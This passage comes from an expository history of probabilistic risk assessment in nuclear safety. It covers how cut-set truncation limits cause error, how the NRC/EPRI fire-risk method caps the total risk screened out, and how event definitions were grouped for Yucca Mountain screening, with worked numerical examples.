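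Whether the discarded cut sets matter depends on how fast their number grows compared with how fast their frequencies fall. In the invented model below, each tenfold reduction in the limit brings in four times as many cut sets as the previous reduction. Their average frequency is a tenth as high, so together they add 40% as much CDF.

| Truncation limit, per year | New cut sets | CDF they add, per year | Total CDF, per year | Increase in total |
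|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 160 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 640 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,560 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% |

If the pattern continued indefinitely, the total would approach 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Stopping at 10⁻⁶ would leave out 40% of it, and stopping at 10⁻⁹ would leave out less than 3%.

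### Testing whether the limit is low enough

An analyst with a real model doesn't know the final total, so the usual approach is to lower the truncation limit until the calculated total barely changes. The American PRA standard, which the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) endorses with exceptions, has a convergence test in which the analyst lowers the limit tenfold at a time until core damage frequency (CDF) changes by less than about 5%. The invented model passes at 10⁻⁹.

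The test measures how much the last step added, not how much the model still leaves out. In the table, the two are close because the additions shrink quickly. Suppose instead that each step brought in nine times as many new cut sets as the one before, and so added 90% as much CDF. When the increase first dropped below 5%, the total would still be missing 28% of its final value. The analyst would probably run out of computing power before then, since that step alone would involve about 300 billion cut sets.

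A model can also pass the convergence test while the limit still excludes most of the risk. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, imagined an analyst who keeps a thousand cut sets at 10⁻⁹ and discards a million at 10⁻¹¹. (PSA, for probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The retained sets add up to 10⁻⁶ and the discarded ones to 10⁻⁵. Lowering the limit from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ would change nothing, so the model would pass. The next tenfold reduction would bring in the discarded sets and multiply the total by eleven. Real frequencies are rarely so neatly separated, but lowering the limit one more step after the model passes would protect against this case.

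Other researchers have tried to estimate the discarded probability directly. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992) gave a method for finding an upper bound on the error from discarding cut sets with more than a chosen number of failures. Jung, Yang and Ha (2005), in *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, built estimates of the discarded probability into their software, so that analysts could see them alongside the result. Čepin (2005), in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, proposed a way of setting truncation limits that was stricter than existing guidance.

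### Comparing truncated results with exact ones

The best check is to calculate the exact answer and compare it with the truncated one. Epstein and Rauzy did this with binary decision diagrams, which branch on whether each component in turn has failed. No two paths through such a diagram can happen together, so their probabilities add up exactly and the software doesn't have to discard any. But the diagrams can need a lot of memory. EPRI's Ken Canavan estimated in 2007 that an exact diagram for a very large PRA would take up about 40 terabytes.

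Epstein presented the comparison to an NRC advisory subcommittee that year, as recorded in the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007). He and Rauzy had used a model of a Japanese plant losing its outside power, with 181 accident sequences. The usual cut-set method overestimated the frequency of 128 sequences and underestimated the other 53, nine of them by between 50% and 100%.

Truncation explains some of the low results, but many of the high ones come from adding the probabilities of overlapping cut sets. Epstein and Rauzy gave the example of a system that fails when any three of its six components fail, each with a probability of 0.1. The system has 20 minimal cut sets, each with a probability of 0.001, so their probabilities add up to 0.02. The exact probability is 0.01585. The sum is too high because it counts a failure of four components four times, once for each set of three.

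Results can also be too high because a cut set lists only what fails, even when the sequence requires some equipment to work. The slide presentation *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* gives an example with three components, each of which fails with a probability of 0.1. An accident occurs if A and B both fail, or if C fails while A works. The exact probability of an accident is 0.1. The minimal cut sets, "A and B" and "C", ignore the condition that A must work, so the probability of at least one of them is 0.109. With a limit of 0.05, the software would discard "A and B", leaving only "C", whose probability of 0.1 matches the exact result.

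The truncated model's total is exactly right, but only because two errors cancel. The model omits a real accident, in which A and B fail while C works, and includes an impossible one, in which A and C fail while B works. With other probabilities the errors wouldn't cancel, so a correct total doesn't prove that the analyst kept the right combinations.

Something similar happened in a full-sized model. Epstein told the NRC subcommittee that when his group checked one of the agency's standard plant models, many sequences had different values from the exact ones and appeared in a different order, but the total core damage frequency was almost identical. He said there was no mathematical reason for the totals to match and called it fortuitous.

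The errors didn't always cancel. For the service water system at Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, the 101 retained cut sets gave a result about one-tenth of the exact value. In another American model, the largest core damage sequence had 462 cut sets, all from the top four levels of a fault tree 133 levels deep. About 95% of the model had no effect on the result. Epstein's group calculated an upper limit for the discarded cut sets, and it exceeded the exact value for the retained ones. This doesn't prove that truncation hid most of the risk, but it means the retained cut sets alone couldn't rule that out.

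### The reply from the industry

Canavan gave the subcommittee more reassuring results. EPRI had tested models from four American utilities, lowering the truncation limit tenfold at a time and calculating separate upper and lower bounds on the exact CDF. In most of the models, CDF became stable at a limit between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ a year. At very low limits, the usual method's estimate eventually rose above the upper bound. It therefore overstated the risk, because double counting added more than truncation still left out.

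Canavan thought the worst discrepancies in Epstein's results were probably in sequences close to the truncation limit, which contribute almost nothing to core damage frequency. John Stetkar, a member of the subcommittee, had asked Epstein whether this was so, but Epstein couldn't remember. Canavan also blamed poor modelling. The method assumes that failures are rare, but some analysts fill their fault trees with events that have a probability of 1. When modelling initiating events, some enter 365, which isn't a probability.

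Epstein questioned the method behind EPRI's bounds. He had recently examined a similar method from another group and found a case where the exact answer fell outside the supposedly guaranteed bounds. The two men also worked for suppliers of competing software. Epstein acknowledged this when he asked for an open standard that would let analysts check one program against another.

Stetkar suggested that both might be right about the models they had studied. In the comparisons he had seen, results for American plants tended to support Canavan and results for European plants tended to support Epstein. He expected truncation to matter more for newer reactors, because their designs are more complex and many of their components have very low failure probabilities. Epstein, whose group had looked closely at perhaps 50 or 60 models, also said that how well the calculation worked depended completely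 on the model. Since EPRI had tested only four, Stetkar's explanation is the most plausible. Truncation seems to have had little effect on total CDF in the American models that EPRI tested, but that result may not hold for other designs.

### Small in the total but large when something breaks

A combination of failures that adds almost nothing to core damage frequency (CDF) can still be important if one of them occurs. Engineers measure this with risk achievement worth, the factor by which CDF would increase if a given component were certain to fail. The NRC and the industry had agreed to give extra attention to components with a value above 2.

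Suppose a plant has a CDF of 10⁻⁶ a year and its analyst discards cut sets below 10⁻¹² a year. One discarded set, just below the limit, contributes about a millionth of CDF and includes a component with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If that component is out of service, the set's frequency rises a millionfold to about 10⁻⁶ a year, and CDF roughly doubles. But if no retained cut set contains the component, its risk achievement worth in the truncated model is 1, meaning that its failure would not change CDF.

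Rauzy told the subcommittee that in a French reference model, a component's value could change from 1 to 10,000 when the analyst lowered the truncation limit. The chairman, George Apostolakis, thought that sounded like an exaggeration. Canavan argued that at the limits American plants used, such jumps would happen only for components that almost never fail.

Those limits were low partly because of this problem. According to Canavan, one American performance index had plants set the limit seven powers of ten below their CDF to stabilise the importance values. For a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵, that means a limit of 10⁻¹², so it would take at least ten million discarded cut sets to equal the calculated CDF. EPRI's models sometimes had three to five million cut sets beyond the top 10,000, so a model could conceivably discard ten million, but they would add up to the CDF only if nearly all of them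 were close to the limit.

### Omissions that can be restored and omissions that can't

Analysts can measure truncation error because the fault tree still contains the components, failure probabilities and logic that define the discarded cut sets. When an analyst lowers the truncation limit, the software can recover those cut sets. Analysts can do something similar with screened-out fire compartments if they restore them to the model.

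A scenario that an analyst dismissed by judgement is harder to recover. The analyst may have written "not credible" in a report without estimating a frequency, or may have written nothing. To measure the omission, somebody has to reconstruct the scenario and estimate its frequency. The pruning experiments suggest that a later reader may not notice that the scenario is missing.

A converged result can't reveal that a hazard is missing from the fault tree. If an analyst deletes the vandalism branch from the car's fault tree, the software will never find a cut set that includes vandalism, however low the truncation limit is set, and the calculated total will still converge.

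## From fixed cutoffs to caps on the sum, 1991 to 2009

American fire risk analysts began with a cutoff that did not limit the total risk they could screen out, but by 2005 they had a method that capped it.

### Looking for weak points

In June 1991 the NRC asked the owners of US nuclear plants to examine whether earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods, or accidents at nearby industrial sites or on transport routes could cause severe accidents at their plants. The programme was called the Individual Plant Examination of External Events, but it also covered fires that start inside the plant. The NRC mainly wanted owners to find weak points and fix them where necessary. It asked for a qualitative understanding of the overall likelihood of core damage, which owners could provide without calculating an accurate total.

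For fires, many owners used EPRI's Fire-Induced Vulnerability Evaluation (FIVE) method. The analyst divided the plant into compartments, estimated how often a fire in each one would lead to core damage, and could drop any compartment whose estimate was below 10⁻⁶ a year.

This cutoff works well for finding weak points. If fires in one cable room would damage the core 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, the room stands out however many minor rooms the analyst drops, and the owner can reroute a cable or install sprinklers. But the cutoff can miss a fire problem that is spread across many rooms. If a plant had 40 rooms at 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year each, none would reach the cutoff, and the analyst would screen out a total of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A cheap remedy, such as stricter control of flammable materials, might help in all 40 rooms but not seem worthwhile for any one of them.

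In the fire method it published with EPRI in 2005, the NRC contrasted its new criteria with the earlier ones, which used a generic fixed cutoff to identify vulnerabilities. The cutoff was reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone later treats the compartments it did not screen out as the plant's whole fire risk.

### Many small changes to a licence

Owners also wanted to use risk estimates to justify changes to their licences, such as testing a pump less often. Judging such a change requires estimates of both the total risk and how much the change would increase it. In 1998 the NRC set out how it would judge these requests in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

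The guide treats an increase in CDF as very small if it is less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and an increase in LERF as very small if it is less than 10⁻⁷. The NRC will consider a very small increase even if the owner hasn't calculated the plant's total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is considerably above 10⁻⁴. For an increase in CDF between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner must show that the total is reasonably likely to be below 10⁻⁴.

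The limit on very small increases is a cutoff for changes instead of accidents, and small changes can add up in the same way. An owner who made 30 changes, each adding 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year to CDF, would raise it by 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year without any single change exceeding the limit. An owner could also split one large modification into several requests that each pass.

Under the guide, owners should therefore assess each request in light of earlier ones and track the cumulative effect. Ideally, the risk model already includes the earlier changes, so the starting CDF for the thirty-first request is higher than it was for the first. This tracking lets the NRC see a rising trend, but it doesn't cap the sum of very small increases. If the plant with 30 changes began with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, its CDF would now be 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, still well below 10⁻⁴.

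Tracking also works only if the model contains the parts of the plant that a change affects. A fire compartment that contributes 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year would fall far below the old FIVE cutoff. If the owner then retired a backup pump, a fire in that compartment might become 50 times more likely to damage the core, and the compartment's contribution would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. That increase is too large to count as very small, but a model without the compartment would not show it.

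### How a room gets its number

EPRI and NRC published *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities* (NUREG/CR-6850) as a draft in October 2004 and in final form in September 2005. The method divides a fire assessment into numbered tasks, and Task 7 contains the rules for quantitative screening. The basic unit is the fire compartment, usually an enclosed room whose boundaries would largely contain a fire's heat and smoke.

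The analyst first estimates how often fires start in each compartment, beginning with frequencies for the whole plant. The draft gives 2.1 × 10⁻² a year for fires involving a plant's pumps. If the plant has 50 pumps and two of them are in one room, the room gets 2/50 of that frequency, or 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The analyst adds similar shares for the room's other equipment.

Some fires start in materials people bring in or during work such as welding. The analyst divides the frequency of general fires of this kind among rooms by rating each room for maintenance, foot traffic and storage. In one of the method's examples, a busy room scores 23 and a quiet one 3, so the busy room gets 88% of the frequency.

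Dividing the plant into more compartments lowers how often fires start in each one, so more compartments can fall below a fixed cutoff. The frequency for the whole plant stays the same, because the compartments' shares always add up to the plant's total.

The analyst then multiplies the compartment's fire frequency by its CCDP, the probability of core damage given a fire. On the first pass, the analyst assumes that the fire disables all the modelled equipment and cables in the compartment. If the two pumps were the only source of fires there, the compartment's CCDP would have to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for its CDF to fall under 10⁻⁷ a year.

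### A limit for each room and a limit for all of them

Task 7 has one set of limits for each compartment and another for all the screened-out compartments together. The final version uses these values:

| Measure | Limit for one compartment | Limit for all screened-out compartments together |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 10⁻⁷ a year | 10% of internal-events CDF |
| LERF | 10⁻⁸ a year | 10% of internal-events LERF |
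| Probability of core damage during an equipment outage (optional) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of a large early release during an equipment outage (optional) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

Internal events here are mainly equipment failures and operator errors, and exclude fires. To be screened out, a compartment must be below every limit the analyst uses. If the total for the screened-out compartments is too high, the analyst lowers the per-compartment limit until the total is low enough.

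For example, a plant with an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year would have a cap of 10⁻⁶. It might have 20 compartments at 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, 20 at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and some higher-frequency ones that the analyst would keep in any case.

| Cutoff for one compartment, per year | Compartments screened out | Their combined CDF, per year | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

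All 40 compartments fall below the starting cutoff, but their total is twice the cap. Lowering the cutoff to 5 × 10⁻⁸ puts the first 20 back into the detailed analysis and leaves only 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year screened out. Under the older fixed cutoff of 10⁻⁶, the analyst could have dropped all 40 and any other compartment up to 12 times as dangerous as the worst of them.

The lower cutoff makes the analyst do slightly more work than the cap requires. Seven of the 20 larger compartments could stay screened out, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, but all 20 have the same CDF, so a single cutoff screens out either all of them or none. Letting the analyst choose which compartments to drop would save some work, but a uniform cutoff is easier for a reviewer to check.

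The analyst could also study the 20 larger compartments more closely. If only a quarter of the fires there were severe enough to damage important equipment, each compartment's CDF would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The CDFs of all 40 compartments would then add up to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and the analyst could screen them all out at the original cutoff. The method includes this step after the first round of screening, when the analyst checks which fire sources could damage nearby equipment, reduces the fire frequencies accordingly, and screens again.

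Under this method, the analyst can go on to screen single fire scenarios within a compartment in the same way, but this step is optional and not recommended. Working with whole compartments gives the analyst fewer opportunities to screen out a risk one part at a time.

### A cap that follows the plant

The draft set the limit on the sum as a percentage rather than a fixed value because a plant's risk measures are specific to that plant and can change when the owner modifies it. A plant with an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year may screen out a total of up to 10⁻⁶, but one at 10⁻⁶ may screen out only 10⁻⁷. In the second plant, a single compartment just below the starting cutoff would use up almost the whole allowance.

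The effect is larger for LERF because estimates differ so much between reactors. If the lowest estimate that Siu and colleagues found covered internal events alone, the cap would be 8 × 10⁻⁹ a year, and a single compartment could fall below the starting cutoff of 10⁻⁸ and still exceed the cap. At the other extreme, the cap would be 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 300 compartments just below the cutoff would not exceed it.

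A percentage also gives a larger fire allowance to a plant with worse equipment. An owner who adds a backup cooling pump may lower the plant's internal-events CDF, and the fire allowance shrinks with it. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep the omission small compared with the rest of the estimate, but it doesn't hold every plant to the same level of safety.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

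The draft and the final version have the same caps on the sum but different starting cutoffs for CDF and LERF. To get the draft's CDF cutoff, the analyst multiplied the highest fire frequency by the CCDP for a general transient, a common disturbance that does little damage by itself. The LERF cutoff used the corresponding probability of a large early release. A compartment could therefore pass if its fires contributed no more to CDF and LERF than the most frequent fire would if it caused only a general transient.

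With a highest fire frequency of 10⁻² a year and a CCDP of 10⁻⁵, the draft's cutoff would be 10⁻⁷ a year. At a plant that copes less well with disturbances and has a CCDP of 10⁻⁴, the cutoff would be 10⁻⁶ a year, so the more vulnerable plant would start with a cutoff ten times looser. The cap would often require lowering that cutoff, but only after the analyst had added up the risks from the compartments.

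The final version replaced this formula with fixed values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ a year. The NRC wanted values high enough to let analysts screen out some compartments but low enough that they would keep every compartment that contributes significantly to risk. At a plant with an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵, the sum can exceed the cap only if more than ten compartments below 10⁻⁷ are screened out.

A change of wording also clarified the cap's purpose. The draft referred to "minimizing" the risk from screened compartments. In *SPLB Comments Based on Review of NUREG/CR-6850*, a collection of comments by NRC reviewers, Gallucci and Wolfgang (2005) suggested that the criteria should instead ensure that this risk is minimal, "thereby justifying their screening", and the final version adopted the phrase. Dropping a compartment therefore requires a low total for all the screened compartments as well as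 a low estimate for that one.

The final version also warned against confusing its screening limits with the limits on licence changes in Regulatory Guide 1.174. At a plant with an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year, the cap on screened-out fires is 10⁻⁶, which happens to equal the largest increase that the guide calls very small. At a plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the cap is five times that increase. An analyst could therefore follow Task 7 correctly and still omit more risk than the change under review would add.

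### Keeping the dropped compartments in the model

A compartment screened out in Task 7 stays in the model with a rougher estimate. Screening only lets the analyst skip the detailed study of how a fire there would spread and which circuits it would damage. The analyst can exclude the compartment's contribution by setting its fire frequency to zero, and can bring it back by restoring the usual frequency.

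This solves much of the problem with the retired backup pump. An analyst assessing that change could restore the compartment, recalculate its CDF without the pump, and find that it rises from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. But an analyst who doesn't think to restore it, and leaves all the screened compartments at zero, will get the same misleading answer as one who deleted them.

The final version added a safeguard missing from the draft's Task 7. At a minimum, analysts should separately add up and report the screened-out CDFs and LERFs, so that users and reviewers know how much risk may remain. They leave this sum out of the main fire total because estimates for the screened compartments may be too pessimistic, while those for the remaining compartments are more realistic.

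Publishing the sum separately is better than adding it to the total or discarding it. In the example with 40 compartments, a reader would see a detailed fire CDF for the rooms the analyst kept and a rough figure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year for those screened out. If a later decision depended on a difference of 10⁻⁷, the reader would know the rough figure needed more work.

### Fires during maintenance

A compartment with a low average risk can become dangerous while other equipment is out of service. For example, a fire that would cut off the plant's outside power is more dangerous while the backup diesel generators are out of service. The optional limits on equipment outages address this problem. The same problem arises when truncated models discard combinations of failures that would matter after another failure.

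The analyst calculates the CDF from fires in the compartment while the most important unaffected equipment is unavailable, then multiplies it by the longest time that the equipment may be out of service. Suppose a compartment normally contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, but 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year when a particular generator is out. If the plant may run without the generator for 14 days, the probability of core damage from fires in that compartment during the outage is:

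5 × 10⁻⁶ × 14/365 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

The compartment passes the ordinary CDF cutoff but fails the outage limit of 10⁻⁷. With an allowed outage of three days, the probability would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and the compartment would pass both.

The caps for outages are fixed numbers, so they aren't looser at a plant with a higher internal-events CDF. But the sum can be hard to interpret. One compartment's worst case may occur when a generator is out of service, and another's when a pump is. If the generator and pump are never out of service together, adding the worst cases overstates the risk during either outage.

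Gallucci and Wolfgang also include an objection to assuming that equipment untouched by the fire is unavailable. Many risk models already contain the average fraction of time each system is out for maintenance, and a fire may start when everything is working. That is a good reason to use the averages when estimating yearly CDF, but someone deciding whether to take a generator out of service this week needs to know the risk while it is out, which the average doesn't show.

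The outage limits were meant mainly for plants that connect their fire model to a risk monitor, a tool that assesses the plant's current condition. Other owners could skip them, or use stricter CDF and LERF cutoffs instead, provided they confirmed that the combined risk during outages stayed within industry limits.

### The cap becomes part of a standard

In February 2009 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) issued a joint PRA standard for reactors at full power. Under requirement QNS-C1 in its fire section, the analyst must verify that the screened-out compartments together contribute only a small amount to CDF and LERF. This check had been part of one recommended method, and reviewers could now apply it as a requirement to any plant's fire assessment.

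The NRC endorsed the standard in March 2009 and left most of that endorsement unchanged in 2020. The endorsement doesn't make the standard legally binding, so an owner may use another approach if it gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its decision.

Peer reviewers from outside the team that built the model usually check whether a PRA meets the standard. When an owner follows the NRC's guide, the agency's staff can concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the basic model in depth. But if the peer reviewers accept a list of compartments without adding up its CDFs, NRC staff may have no reason to check the sum.

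### Ten per cent of what?

No calculation shows that 10% is the right limit. The same logic would support a cap of 5%, which would mean more work for the analyst, or 20%, which would mean less. The best defence of 10% is that an error of that size is small compared with other uncertainties in a fire assessment. For example, when the NRC and EPRI estimated how often fires start, they began with a range of possible distributions for each source, and the central one had a 95th percentile ten times its median.

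But uncertainty in a fire frequency can make the estimated risk too high or too low, whereas leaving out a compartment always lowers it. The omission is unlikely to affect a ranking of the plant's worst rooms, but it could matter when an owner is close to a limit or is comparing two designs with similar risks.

The baseline matters at least as much as the percentage applied to it. The table below shows the caps for three plants that all have an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year but very different fire risks.

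| Fire CDF from the compartments kept, per year | Cap at 10% of internal-events CDF | Cap at 10% of that fire CDF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the first plant, an analyst using the internal-events baseline could screen out almost 10⁻⁶ a year of fire risk and keep only 2 × 10⁻⁶. The analysis would omit a third of the fire risk, although that amount would be small compared with the plant's overall CDF. At the third plant, a cap based on fire CDF would allow an omission equal to half of the internal-events CDF.

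The internal-events baseline is practical because the analyst needs the internal-events model anyway to calculate what happens after a fire, so the cap is known before fire screening begins. A cap based on fire CDF would change as the analyst refined the fire estimates. If closer study halved the CDF of the remaining compartments, the allowance for the screened ones would also halve, and some of those might have to be returned to the analysis.

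### An allowance for every hazard

The cap in Task 7 covers only fires. If analysts applied the same rule to internal floods, earthquakes and high winds, they could screen out up to 10% of the internal-events CDF for each hazard group. For a plant with an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year, the total across all four groups, including fires, could reach 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 40% of that CDF. The true figure could be higher or lower because the screening criteria for external hazards differ from those for fires, but a cap on one group can't limit the total risk screened out across all of them.

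A plant could instead have a single cap for all hazard groups and divide it among them. British aviation regulators did something similar when they divided a total among 100 failure conditions, but they had to guess how many conditions there were. A nuclear plant has only a few hazard groups, and the analyst knows which ones the assessment covers. Deciding how to divide the cap is harder, because equal shares would give too much to a hazard that barely affects the site and too little to one with many minor scenarios.

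If analysts reported each sum separately, as the final fire method requires, a reviewer could at least add them up. The reviewer would still have to allow for differences in how analysts had produced the estimates. For example, a fire sum calculated by assuming that every fire destroys everything in a room isn't directly comparable with a flood sum based on detailed modelling.

Even for fires, the cap does not cover every omission. Before Task 7, the analyst screens out some compartments qualitatively and calculates fire frequencies only for the rest, so the dismissed compartments have no CDF to add to the sum. The method also covers only fires that occur while the plant is producing power, not those during refuelling and other shutdowns, when workers may be welding and some safety equipment may be out of service.

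### When the estimates are deliberately pessimistic

As with other kinds of screening, the estimates that go into the sum are usually too high. In early screening, the method even lets the analyst assume two failures that can't happen together, because the error is on the safe side. For example, the analyst can assume both that a circuit breaker opens by mistake and cuts off outside power, and that the same breaker fails to open and prevents a backup generator from connecting.

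Suppose the 20 compartments left out of the earlier example have a combined estimated CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, but their true combined CDF is a fifth of that, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The omitted risk would then equal only 0.8% of the plant's internal-events CDF. The estimated sum could even exceed the cap when the true sum was well below it.

The cap is therefore sometimes wasteful, but still useful. An analyst whose sum is too high can keep more compartments or improve the estimates, and either makes the assessment more accurate. The danger is in underestimating some of the inputs, which can make the sum look safely small.

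Fire frequencies might be too low because EPRI's database doesn't contain every fire. Plants had reported anywhere from 0.1 to more than 6 fires per reactor-year. According to the final version of the method, this variation came from differences in how plants recorded fires and how the data were collected. EPRI didn't try to estimate how many fires were missing. Gallucci and Wolfgang report that a reviewer asked whether the uncertainty in the frequencies allowed for the missing fires.

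The NRC and EPRI gave two answers to the problem of under-reporting. Their calculation counted only fires that threatened plant safety or could have, so missing reports of trivial fires would not necessarily make the result too low. Their estimates also included the variation between plants, which may have accounted for some of the under-reporting. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how many serious fires went unrecorded.

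The draft said that analysts weren't expected to carry out uncertainty analyses on the parts they had screened out. The reviewers agreed, but noted that it might be appropriate to test how sensitive the results were to the assumptions. In the example, the screened-out sum of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year would stay within the cap even if all the fire frequencies were twice as high, but a sum of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would exceed it if they were only 12% higher. It is therefore more useful to a reviewer if the analyst reports how far the sum is below the cap, not only that the plant passed.

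## Rules on how finely events may be divided, 1985 to 2026

A cap on the sum, like the one in the fire method, requires an estimate for every item an analyst drops. The rules for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, have no such cap. They depend on analysts defining events broadly before comparing them with a cutoff. Designers of advanced reactors can use a newer method that combines broad groups with limits on the total.

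### One chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years

In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued general standards for nuclear waste disposal. The accompanying guidance let assessors ignore "categories of events or processes" with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. The rules for Yucca Mountain later used the same cutoff.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) applied for a licence to build the Yucca Mountain repository in June 2008. Two years later the Obama administration and Congress effectively stopped the project by cutting off its funding, according to *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2013). By then DOE had spent decades deciding which possible futures to model.

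DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR* starts its safety case with a list of features, events and processes. A feature is an object, structure or condition, such as a waste package. An event happens quickly compared with the period under study, such as magma breaking into the repository. A process, such as corrosion, continues for much or all of that period. Analysts combine these items into scenarios.

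DOE could exclude an item if a regulation ruled it out, if it was too improbable, or if leaving it out would not significantly change the results. In 2008 the EPA restated the probability cutoff as one chance in 100 million per year. J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces the amended section, which has no instruction on how broadly DOE must define an event before estimating its probability.

For an event with a constant rate, the old and new cutoffs are equivalent, since 10⁻⁸ a year for 10,000 years comes to 10⁻⁴. They can differ for an event that has only one opportunity to occur. Suppose there is a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance that workers seal a defective container into the repository. That is half the old cutoff, but if the analyst assigns the whole chance to the first year, it is 5,000 times the new one. Rechard and colleagues point out that early container failures could change from excluded to included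 unless the analyst spread their probability over time.

### Dividing by year, size or circumstance

Swift, Barr and colleagues (1999), a team of DOE contractors, give the clearest warning against defining events too narrowly in *Feature, Event, and Process Screening and Scenario Development*. Their example is an analyst who defines 10,000 different earthquakes, each in a different year. They wanted analysts to estimate the probability of earthquakes over the whole 10,000 years instead.

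The table applies this trick to an invented earthquake with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and applies similar tricks to two of DOE's estimates.

| Event | Invented division | Chance of each part over 10,000 years | Chance of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake at 10⁻⁵ a year | 10,000 separate years | 10⁻⁵ | about 9.5% |
| Ground motion with a peak speed between 2.44 and 4.07 metres per second | 50 equally likely bands of speed | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44% |
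| Magma entering the repository | Two equally likely cases, with and without some other event | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.017% |

Each event as a whole exceeds the cutoff of 10⁻⁴, but all of its parts fall below it. The annual cutoff makes only the first of the three divisions useless, because the chance of the earthquake in any given year is still 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the annual cutoff.

DOE's mean estimate for the magma event was 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, less than twice the cutoff, so dividing the event into two equal parts would have been enough to screen it out. In 2000, magma was the only disruptive event in DOE's assessment, according to *TSPA-SR Features, Events, and Processes Approach* (Swift, 2000). Without it, the assessment would have covered only an undisturbed repository.

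The NRC's licensing regulation for Yucca Mountain addresses the problem by defining an event class as all the specific initiating events that share a natural cause. The class for earthquakes, for example, includes the full range of credible earthquakes at the site. DOE extended the idea to events that share any useful characteristic. Its igneous class covered every future in which magma reached the repository, whatever else happened.

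According to Rechard and colleagues, the glossary of the NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan* defines a scenario class as a set of related scenarios similar enough to combine for screening. Analysts could disagree about what counts as similar enough, but one who divided a single volcanic hazard into two would at least have to explain why the two parts didn't belong together.

### From 1,792 entries to 374

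DOE's contractors first expanded the list by combining earlier Yucca Mountain studies with an international list from the Nuclear Energy Agency, which drew on waste programmes in several countries. By June 2000 their database had 1,792 entries. Many were duplicates; for example, each national programme had contributed its own entry for a meteorite strike.

The contractors then classified each entry as primary or secondary. They wrote a detailed screening argument for each primary entry and assigned redundant or narrow entries to the primary entry that covered them. Swift told the NRC that one purpose was to avoid excessively narrow definitions, in line with the agency's guidance. The database recorded these assignments, so a reviewer could trace each secondary entry to its primary entry.

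DOE used a list of 328 items when it recommended the site and one of 374 when it applied for the licence. The shorter list was partly the result of grouping, but the contractors also set aside entries that couldn't apply to Yucca Mountain, such as those specific to repositories in salt.

Swift and colleagues acknowledged that no level of detail is uniquely correct and recommended the coarsest level that would still support a sound technical argument. This is a sensible default for a probability cutoff, because merging events can only raise the probability that an analyst compares with the cutoff. But a small meteorite is far more likely to strike than one big enough to damage the repository, so a single entry for "meteorites" would exceed the cutoff because of strikes that do no harm. The contractors proposed excluding large meteorites as improbable and small ones as harmless.

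### Following one hazard through the screening

DOE's treatment of nuclear criticality shows how grouping events affects an estimate. Criticality is a self-sustaining chain reaction, which in a repository could produce heat and more radioactive material. It could start inside a waste package only if the package were damaged, water got in, and the contents degraded, shifted or lacked the material that absorbs neutrons.

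DOE's list had 16 criticality items, one for each combination of four settings and four causes. The settings were an intact package, a degraded package, the tunnel around the packages and the rock beyond it. The causes were ordinary conditions, earthquakes, rockfall and magma. DOE screened out each item individually, but it also combined all 16 into one event class and compared the total with 10⁻⁴.

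DOE calculated the probabilities of four ways in which a badly loaded or badly made package could become critical under ordinary conditions. Over 10,000 years, these probabilities ranged from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ and added up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

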